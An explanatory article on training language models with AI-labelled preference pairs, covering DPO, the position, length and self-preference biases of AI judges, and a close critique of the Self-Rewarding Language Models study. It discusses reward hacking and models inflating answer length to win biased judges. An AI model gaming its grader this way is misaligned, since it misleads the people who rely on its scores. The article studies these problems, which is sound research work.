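# Preference data made by AI judges: self-rewarding bias, external tools and the effect on alignment

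## What preference pairs are and how a model is trained on them

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous corpus to predict what text comes next, and then train it further to answer questions in a way people find useful. In much of this second stage, called post-training, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and the training procedure shifts the model towards that answer. The prompt together with its two marked answers is a preference pair.

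At first, people labeled nearly all preference pairs. Language models now label a large share of them, a practice that Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI work brought to large-scale training. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), says that a strong model chose the preferred and rejected responses in most of the popular datasets for this kind of tuning.

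### One pair, step by step

A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so a developer who gives it the same prompt twice can get two different answers. For the prompt "Which planet has the most known moons?", the first might be "Saturn." and the second "Jupiter definitely has the most known moons. As the largest planet it has the strongest gravity, and it has captured more of them than any other planet." A competent judge marks the first as better, so it becomes the preferred, or chosen, answer, and the second becomes the dispreferred, or rejected, one.

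Making a preference pair takes four steps: choosing a prompt, sampling some answers, judging them, and keeping a better and a worse one. When there are more than two answers, developers must also decide which ones to pair. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the team trained on every pair the ranking implied. For UltraFeedback, a widely used AI-labelled dataset, the team paired the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

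Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the rejected one, and that both may be wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce these ratings to "better" and "worse" before training, so clear and marginal preferences look the same in the data.

### Who writes, who judges, and what the judge may look up

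Every preference pair reflects three decisions that people often fail to distinguish when they discuss "AI feedback". The table shows the usual arrangement for each of three ways of labelling. "Target model" means the model being trained.

| | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | What the judge may consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelling | Usually the target model or a close relative | Annotators, often paid | Written guidelines, their own knowledge, sometimes the web |
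| Separate AI judge | The target model, or a pool of other models | A different language model | Its prompt and what it learned in training; sometimes search, code execution or worked examples |
| Self-rewarding | The target model | The same model, under a judging prompt | Usually only the prompt and its own weights |

The columns are independent of each other. A developer can give a self-rewarding model a search engine, or give a separate judge no extra help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large labelling project in which the third column would include several kinds of help. The AI judges received the same guideline as the human annotators and up to eight already labelled pairs as examples. Some of the later judges could also search the web, and the team deleted the search advice from the guideline for those that could not.

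The first column matters because of on-policy data, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines as answers sampled from the model in training, in its current or immediately preceding state. The paper contrasts this with off-policy data, which a different model writes, and offline data, which comes from a fixed dataset. Lambert uses the term more loosely to include answers from the same family of models. The argument for on-policy data is that preference training changes the probability of particular strings of words, and changing the probability of strings the target model would never produce may do little for the ones it does produce.

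It is still unclear how much this matters. Datasets from around the release of Tülu 3, an open model of late 2024, supported mixing in some of the target model's own answers. The teams behind two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, instead labeled answers by which model wrote them, taking every chosen answer from a large Qwen 3 model and every rejected answer from a very small one. They theorized that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

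Price explains much of the move to AI judges. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about one US dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a comparable gap on the simpler task of labeling TikTok comments for hate speech, where a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label cost about a tenth of a cent.

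### From a label to a change in the model

To train on labels, a developer needs a formula that connects "this answer won" to some quantity the computer can adjust. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies to contests of any kind:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.5. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has a probability of 0.73,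 and if they differ by two points, 0.88.

In the older way of using this formula, developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$. They then use reinforcement learning to push the target model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Wang and colleagues note that this pipeline keeps four models in memory at once.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any scoring function $r$, the best possible model under the drift penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that equation expresses the score of an answer through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that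 depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for one pair, the number that training tries to make small, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
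- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the target model from before this training.
- $s(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer. It is above zero if training has made the answer more likely and below zero if training has made it less likely.
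- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. A higher value means a stronger penalty for drift.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio margin. It measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one since training began. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset.

### What a wrong label does

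In the moons example, suppose that after some training the target model gives "Saturn" about 20 times the reference model's probability, a log-ratio of 3, and gives the Jupiter answer about a seventh of the reference model's probability, a log-ratio of −2. The margin is 3 − (−2) = 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the modelled preference for Saturn is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. At the start of training the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69, so training has moved the model in the right direction and will continue to do so.

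If the judge mistakenly marks Jupiter as the better answer, the model and its probabilities stay the same, but the margin becomes −5, the modelled preference for the supposed winner falls to 0.38, and the loss rises to 0.97. The update then makes "Jupiter" more likely and "Saturn" less likely.

A flipped label also produces a stronger update than the correct one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO weights each pair by one minus the modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred, so pairs where the model disagrees with the label count for more. The weight is 0.38 with the correct label and 0.62 with the flipped label, about 1.6 times as much. If training had already raised the margin to 20, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88, a ratio of more than seven. DPO cannot distinguish a model's error from a judge's, so a bad label gets more weight the more strongly the model prefers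 the right answer.

The lasting damage from this depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If a judge errs at random on one in ten pairs like this one, the opposing updates balance when the modelled preference for Saturn reaches 0.9, because nine correct labels at a weight of 0.1 offset one wrong label at a weight of 0.9. The model ends up less confident than it should be, but it still prefers the correct answer. But a judge that always marks the longer answer as better mislabels every pair in which the longer answer is worse, and more data of the same kind strengthens the mistake.

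Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. If so, the pattern of an AI judge's errors is a better guide to its value for training than its average accuracy. Conservative DPO, a variant of DPO, assumes that a fixed percentage of labels is wrong, which suits random mistakes much better than consistent ones.

Results in practice are often less favorable than in the example. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both, though it lowers the rejected one more. Where the lost probability goes is not well understood.

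### How developers prompt a judge

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt that describes the job. The simplest prompt contains one answer and an instruction to score it, say from 1 to 5. The judge scores each answer separately, and the developer keeps a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer as the pair.

A pairwise prompt shows both answers and asks which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did the most to establish the practice, used a template that asks the judge to explain its comparison and then output A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

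A rubric breaks a vague question of quality into a list of narrower criteria, often written for the particular prompt. Another model usually writes them. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include having exactly five artefacts and drawing each from a different culture and period.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It can persist even when the judge is told to ignore the order of the answers. The 2023 paper tested for it with pairs of answers of similar quality, made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. Most judges favored whichever answer came first.

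Newer judges generally have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first slot half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from one half by 0.002. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, deviated by 0.192, so it picked one slot about 69 per cent of the time. Frontier and reasoning models were less biased but still showed some bias.

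Studies disagree about which position judges favor. On a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) examined the comparisons in which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. GPT-4o-mini had picked the second answer shown both times in 83 per cent of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 87 per cent. Yet *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but the conflicting results suggest that a single measurement of a judge's bias can't be used to correct its verdicts everywhere.

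The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge both orders of the answers and keep only the verdicts that agree, or at least to randomise the order. This matters most for on-policy pairs, because two samples from the same model are often close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest in such close comparisons. Order can still matter when a judge scores against a rubric, since the score options and the criteria have to be listed in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six open-weight judges for this by rotating both lists.

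Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers whether or not they are better. The 2023 paper padded 23 answers with repetitive list items and found that the padding could mislead every judge it tried, though it misled GPT-4 much less than the others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may fail on another's.

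Judges can also be biased by style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes judges that reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. The Jupiter answer is both long and confident in tone, and biased judges would favor it for both reasons. Judges may also rate their own answers higher than they deserve (self-preference bias), which is an obvious worry when the same model writes and judges the answers.

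These biases affect the testing of models as well as their training, because researchers often measure progress by a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge model prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's. A model can raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this type, therefore reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from several factors, including the difference in length between the two answers, then sets that difference to zero and calculates how often the model would have won. This corrects only for length. If the judge that labelled the training pairs and the judge that scores the test both favour confident prose, writing more confidently will still raise the length-controlled win rate, even if the answers are no better.

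## Self-Rewarding Language Models: one model writes and grades its own answers

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried doing without a separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they had one model write answers, grade them and train on its own grades over several rounds. The models they used are now dated. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to score many of the tests. Later work still uses the design. For example, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) starts from the same two kinds of seed data and applies the loop to individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

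### The argument for shared weights

In the older pipeline, developers fit a reward model to human labels, then freeze it and use it to train the target model. Yuan and colleagues argued that human ability may cap what the reward model can recognise as good, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the target model trains. They reasoned that a model meant to surpass people would eventually need feedback better than people can give.

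"Self-Rewarding Language Models" proposed using the same model to write answers and grade them. Grading an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading. If it does, each round of training improves both the model's answers and its grading, and the next round starts from better preference pairs.

The claim about frozen judges needs qualifying because developers can always collect new human labels and retrain the reward model. Yuan and colleagues seem to have accepted this. Their preprint's abstract said that frozen reward models cannot improve during training, while the version published at ICML in July 2024 claims only that reward models need more human preference data to improve. The remaining reasons to prefer a self-judging model are that it saves the cost of those labels and might surpass the human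 level.

A 2023 method called Iterative DPO had already repeated DPO on a model's latest answers, using a fixed external reward model to judge them. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" instead has the model judge its own answers.

### Where the human data comes in

The team started with two small sets of training examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote the answers and other people ranked them. The team used the first set to teach the base model to answer questions. It has 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers, all in English and from the opening turn of a conversation.

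The second set teaches the model to grade answers. Open Assistant has rankings but no written critiques or scores out of 5, so the team had a model write them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the 3,200 answers alone to make what they call the SFT baseline (for supervised fine-tuning, or training a model to copy example answers). They then asked this baseline to grade the ranked answers, with a short justification and a score for each, and kept only the gradings where the order of the scores agreed with the human order. They also removed some of the gradings with a score of 4, which the baseline gave far too often. This left 1,630 training examples.

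A model wrote the judging examples, but human rankings determined which ones were kept, so the judge has already learned from human preferences when the loop starts. "Self-rewarding" describes only the later rounds, when nobody labels preference pairs.

Fine-tuning the base model on both sets together produces the first model in the series, M1.

### One round of the loop

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. Filters remove prompts that are too similar to existing ones.
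2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. M1 grades every answer out of 5. Its grades vary from one attempt to the next, so it grades each answer three times and the team takes the average.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the team drops the prompt.
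5. DPO trains M1 on the resulting pairs, and the result is M2.

M2 then goes through the same steps with new prompts, and training on its pairs gives M3. The strength of the penalty for drift, β, was 0.1 throughout.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues report using about 5,000 prompts in the first round and about 15,000 in the second, so the share of prompts that yielded a usable pair fell from roughly 79 per cent to 46 per cent. They do not explain the drop. M2 may have more often given all four of its answers the same average score. This could happen if the answers grew more alike or if the judge became less able to tell them apart, and in either case the model would learn less from each new prompt.

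Two outside models were also involved. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had been trained on more than a million human annotations. This probably matters little, since M1, M2 and M3 could all write reasonable prompts when the team tried them on 30 cases. Claude 2 had a more important role. Although the model's own grades guided its training, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop. During DPO, the team saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy.

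### What the judge prompt rewards

Under the grading prompt, the model gives each answer up to five points, one at a time. The first is for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth is for a clear, comprehensive and well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth is for an engaging, insightful answer that is tailored to the question, reflects expert knowledge and contains no extraneous information. The model must justify its total in up to 100 words before it gives the score.

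None of the five criteria is directly about whether the answer is true. "Expert knowledge" comes closest, but a judge can only recognise expertise in a subject it has learned. In the moons example, a judge that had not learned the answer could easily give the fourth point to the wordy Jupiter answer for being comprehensive and deny it to the one-word "Saturn".

The prompt also tells the model to use "web search knowledge as necessary", a phrase the team took from an earlier project's prompt. The model could not search the web, as the team mentions in a footnote. The instruction can't have added any information, and at worst it may have encouraged the model to grade as though it had checked facts that it had not.

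The wording of a judge prompt can matter more than training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested the SFT baseline with two prompts and measured how often its scores put two answers in the same order as human rankings. With the additive prompt, the model agreed with people on 65.1 per cent of pairs. With the earlier project's prompt, which also used a 5-point scale but described each score as a separate category of quality, it agreed on only 26.6 per cent, and its scores had a slight negative correlation with the human rankings. The paper suggests that the model struggled to break a multiple-choice question into smaller judgements.

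Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. Two rounds of self-training then added 3 points. By this measure, the model had most of its skill as a judge before it graded any of its own answers for training.

### What rose and what fell

The table shows the main results for the three models.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
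| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds, and M3 finished above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, although it began with only a few thousand public examples. GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders. M2 beat M1 on 55.5 per cent of these prompts and lost on 11.7 per cent, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7 per cent and lost on 12.5 per cent, with the rest tied.

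But these win rates are not corrected for length, and M3's answers were well over twice as long as M1's. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" acknowledges that length may explain part of the gain, and its breakdown of the test gives a reason to think it does. For that breakdown, GPT-4 estimated how long a good answer to each AlpacaEval prompt should be. It chose three sentences or fewer for 504 of the 805 prompts, and two paragraphs or more for only 32. M3's answers averaged over 400 words, yet the same version of GPT-4 preferred them more often than it had preferred M1's shorter ones, including on prompts where it had expected a single sentence.

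This means that the win rates cannot distinguish better answers from longer ones. The longer answers were not necessarily worse, since some of the extra text was probably useful.

A training pair printed by Yuan and colleagues suggests how the answers could have become longer. The prompt asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both of M1's answers list the same eight tips in nearly the same words. The winner also names three editing apps and adds a closing paragraph telling the reader to practise, but the two answers otherwise differ little. One pair can't establish a pattern, but if many pairs looked like this, DPO would have trained the model to add closing paragraphs.

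From M1 to M3, scores fell on seven of nine standard benchmarks, stayed level on one and rose slightly on one. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes performance as roughly maintained. It explains the drops by saying that the Open Assistant prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test, and that earlier work at OpenAI had found similar losses after preference training. It also points out that several of the benchmarks measure which of a few given options the model assigns the highest probability, which is very different from what the loop trains.

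That second explanation works for ARC-Challenge, but GSM8K and Natural Questions require the model to produce an answer. A wordier style might lower its scores there, because scoring requires an exact match, or the model may have become slightly less accurate. On GSM8K, M3 still scored above both the original Llama 2 70B (56.80) and the SFT baseline (50.72), so the self-graded rounds lost only part of the gain from the seed data.

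Gains on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, were similarly uneven. The overall score rose from 6.78 to 7.25. The average for writing, humanities and similar subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10, but the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. "Self-Rewarding Language Models" suggests that the method helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This makes sense, because the loop had no source of new facts.

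### The human check

Since a language model supplied both the training signal and most of the test results, the team also ran a small human evaluation. They picked 50 of the 256 prompts and compared the SFT baseline's answers with those of each of M1, M2 and M3. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority vote decided the result.

| Compared with the SFT baseline | Wins | Ties | Losses |
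|---|---|---|---|
| M1, judged by people | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| M2, judged by people | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| M3, judged by people | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| M3, judged by GPT-4 on all 256 prompts | 62.5% | 27.7% | 9.8% |

Human evaluators agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better than the baseline, which is the study's best evidence that the improvement was real. They were less impressed with M1, which GPT-4 had rated about equal to the baseline.

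The test has limits. The annotators were the authors, who could not see the models' names but could see how long the answers were, and people often like longer answers too. M3 had only five more wins and one fewer loss than M2 out of 50, and nobody compared the two directly.

### How much of the gain came from the judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* emphasises that the judge improved over the rounds even though it got no new judging examples, and attributes this to the model's general improvement at following instructions. Agreement with human rankings rose only slightly, by 1.7 points and then by 1.3. Other measures of judging were mixed in the last round: the rank correlations improved, the share of prompts where its ranking matched the human one exactly stayed at 14.3 per cent, and the answers it gave full marks were slightly less often the ones people had ranked first. The test set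 has only about 540 examples and the paper reports no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

The study does not directly test whether this small improvement in judging helped M3. It could have done so by having a frozen M1 grade M2's answers, training a model on those grades, and comparing that model with M3. If the two had performed equally well, the gain from M2 to M3 would be due to repeated DPO rather than the improved judge. Without that comparison, the gain could have come from either.

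In a side experiment, the team ran the loop again without the 1,630 judging examples, so the SFT baseline, with its 65.1 per cent agreement, acted as the first judge. It often ignored the scoring format, and the scores it did give tended to be 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The first round still produced a model that beat the baseline on 46.5 per cent of prompts and lost on 18.8 per cent. The main version of M2, which had a much more accurate judge and seven times as many pairs, beat the baseline on 49.2 per cent and lost on 14.5 per cent.

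So a poor judge and a few hundred pairs produced a large part of the first round's gain. In a direct comparison of the two first-round models, the one with the better judge won 34.8 per cent to 28.5 per cent, and after the second round the lead grew to 38.7 per cent against 16.8 per cent. The better judge seems to have helped, and to have helped more as the rounds went on, but the number of pairs changed along with the quality of the judge, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

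The team also tested whether the model could improve without preference pairs. They took 11,254 answers to which the model had given full marks and added them to the ordinary fine-tuning data, with no rejected answers and no DPO. The resulting model was no better than the SFT baseline, winning 29 per cent of comparisons and losing 30 per cent. They found no setting in which this approach worked.

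A plausible explanation is that the model could already write these answers, so copying them changed it very little. With a pair, the difference between the two answers shows the model how to change. The finding fits later teams' argument that contrast matters more than who wrote the answers. It also means that the method depends heavily on what distinguishes the winner from the loser. If the winner is mainly longer, the model will learn to write longer answers.

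### What the study can and cannot show about bias

If a self-grading model overrates all its own answers by the same amount, the bias does no harm in this loop. For example, if the judge adds half a point to anything it wrote, all four candidates gain half a point because they come from the same model, and the same answers still rank first and last. The bonus cancels, much as the prompt-dependent term cancels in the derivation of DPO.

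A bonus that varies between the four answers does not cancel out. The judge might give more credit to the answer most typical of its own style, or to one that repeats an error it learned in training. If the model has wrongly learned that Jupiter has the most known moons, perhaps three of its four answers will name Jupiter, and it may then mark down the one that names Saturn. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, studies a version of self-rewarding in which this tendency is the entire reward, because each answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Yuan and colleagues used written grades, which leave more room for the model to mark down its most likely answer, but the answers and grades still draw on the same knowledge.

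Their measurements could not have detected this kind of bias. The figures for agreement with human rankings come from Open Assistant, where people wrote the answers, so they show how well the model grades those answers, not its own. To test how well it grades its own, the team would have needed to have people rank the four candidates for a sample of prompts and compare those rankings with the model's scores. The test with 50 prompts compared the models' answers with the baseline's and did not check the grades. A model could agree more closely with the Open Assistant rankings in each round while still making the same mistakes about its own answers.

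Length is the only bias for which the study has real evidence, and its cause is uncertain. The model may have graded longer answers more highly, and Claude 2 may have favoured them when it chose the checkpoints. The grading prompt discourages extraneous information but gives no other instruction about length. The judge prompt in a later self-rewarding paper, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), explicitly tells the model not to let length influence its verdict.

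The experiment is also too short to show whether biases build up over time. The main version has three models and only two rounds of self-graded training. For the ICML version, Yuan and colleagues added one more round, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 22.97 per cent. The gains from successive rounds were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the researchers expected them to run out. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues later blamed this quick levelling-off on methods that improve a model's answers but neglect its ability to judge, and they set out to fix that. A smaller model might also behave differently from the 70-billion-parameter one used here. The team behind Anyprefer, a system that gives the judge outside tools, later reran self-rewarding on a 7B model.

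"Self-Rewarding Language Models" acknowledges most of these gaps. It calls for more work on length, on the use of language models for both training and testing, and on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. The researchers did no safety evaluation, but they hoped that a judge that improves each round might, at best, learn to catch dangerous answers that earlier versions missed. Nothing in the experiment encouraged this, because the grading prompt gives all five of its points for relevance, usefulness and good writing, and a clear, expert answer to a dangerous request could earn every one.

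## Whether AI judges favour their own answers and share their own mistakes

The usual worry about a model that grades itself is that it will pick its own answer over another model's more often than it should. This self-preference bias can distort a leaderboard, or a training set whose candidate answers come from several models. It does much less damage in the self-rewarding loop, where the same model writes all the candidates and any bonus they share cancels out.

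The greater danger in that loop is correlated error, where the judge accepts a mistake it would have made itself. A model that has wrongly learned that Jupiter has the most moons would mark that answer correct even without recognising it as its own, and so would another model that has learned the same error.

Researchers test for self-preference by having a judge compare its own answers with other models' answers. They test for correlated error by checking a judge's marks against known correct answers, or by comparing the mistakes of several judges. Neither test normally has a judge choose between two of its own answers, as self-rewarding does, so applying the results to self-rewarding takes some inference.

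### Favouritism as an excess over quality

An AI judge that picks its own answer over a rival's in 60 per cent of comparisons isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. Self-preference is the amount by which that rate exceeds the rate at which independent raters pick the judge's answers in the same comparisons. If the raters pick them in 55 per cent, the judge favours its own answers by 5 points. If the raters pick them in 70 per cent, the judge underrates its own answers by 10 points, even though it still picks them most of the time.

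A medical study shows that the raw win rate can be badly misleading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers unnamed and in random order. The team measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the seven other models minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. A result of +1 means that the model ranked its own answer one place better than the others did on average.

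| Model | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
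| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate when judging its own answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers first, and its bias was below average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers below most of their rivals, but still about a third of a place higher than the other judges did, a bias that win rate alone would not show.

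Raw scores can also mislead. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above nearly all their rivals. It may be a strict judge that marks other models' answers down even further.

The study used other AI judges as its baseline because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the cause of the 1.22-place bias is unclear. A model that writes a medical claim will probably also agree with it when judging, since the same weights produce both the claim and the verdict. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from the model applying the same belief in both roles, whether or not that belief is correct, and the rest from a preference for a certain kind of answer.

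### The early finding and a missing control

The best-known explanation of self-preference is that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They fine-tuned models on small numbers of examples to change how well the models recognised their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose in line with recognition. They called this initial evidence for their explanation.

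Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argued that this experiment and several later ones lacked a control. A judge that votes for its own bad answer often can't solve the question itself, so it may be guessing. They therefore measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was worse than a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

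On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, 11 judges gave their own inferior answers an average vote of 39 per cent, only 2 points more than they gave other models' inferior answers. The difference was unlikely to be chance for only two judges, both large Qwen models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the judges gave their own inferior answers an average vote of 49 per cent, 7 points more than they gave other models', and the difference was clearly above zero for seven of the 11. The control thus removed most of the apparent bias on both tests, but some real bias remained on MMLU.

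The remainder on MMLU grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. However, larger models make fewer mistakes, so the 72B figure is based on only 50 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues also reran the 2024 test on news summaries, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This weakens the claim that these models favoured their own summaries to begin with, but it doesn't overturn the fine-tuning result, which was about what happens when recognition changes.

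The part of the effect that the control removes also matters to anyone making training data, because a judge that gives a worse answer a 39 per cent chance of winning will produce many wrong labels, whoever wrote the answer. The results also held when the team used only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge. A judge can thus be misled by its own mistake in another model's answer, which is a form of correlated error.

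### Judges that mark themselves down

Measurements differ on whether judges usually favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found eight biased towards their own answers, nine biased against them and three with almost no bias.

Each of 20 models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Two answers to a prompt counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The measure of bias is how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

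LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer whichever order the answers appeared in for 74 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer twice when the order changed, so a score near zero is not always a sign of fairness.

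Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it probably can't remove them completely. In the baseline pairs, the answer being counted is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one, so a preference for length can't push the baseline above half. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them will keep choosing its own, and the excess over the baseline will look like self-preference. The definition of "equally good" is also imperfect. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automated classification on 79.8 per cent of pairs, although the team had deliberately chosen close cases.

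Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had 12 models judge the same pairs. They looked at 12 combinations in which the judge either had written one of the answers or belonged to the same family as the writer. In nine, the judge favoured the related answer more than people did, by 5.2 to 11 points. Relative to people, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. On average, the excess preference for related answers was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and smallest for safety (1.7).

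The human baseline suits preference training best because the labels are usually meant to stand in for human ones. Measured against it, AI judges typically seem to favour their own answers by several points, but the bias varies widely between judges and is occasionally reversed. The baseline has errors, since one person labelled each pair and another reviewed the label. The judges are also older models than those in the medical study.

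### Familiar text

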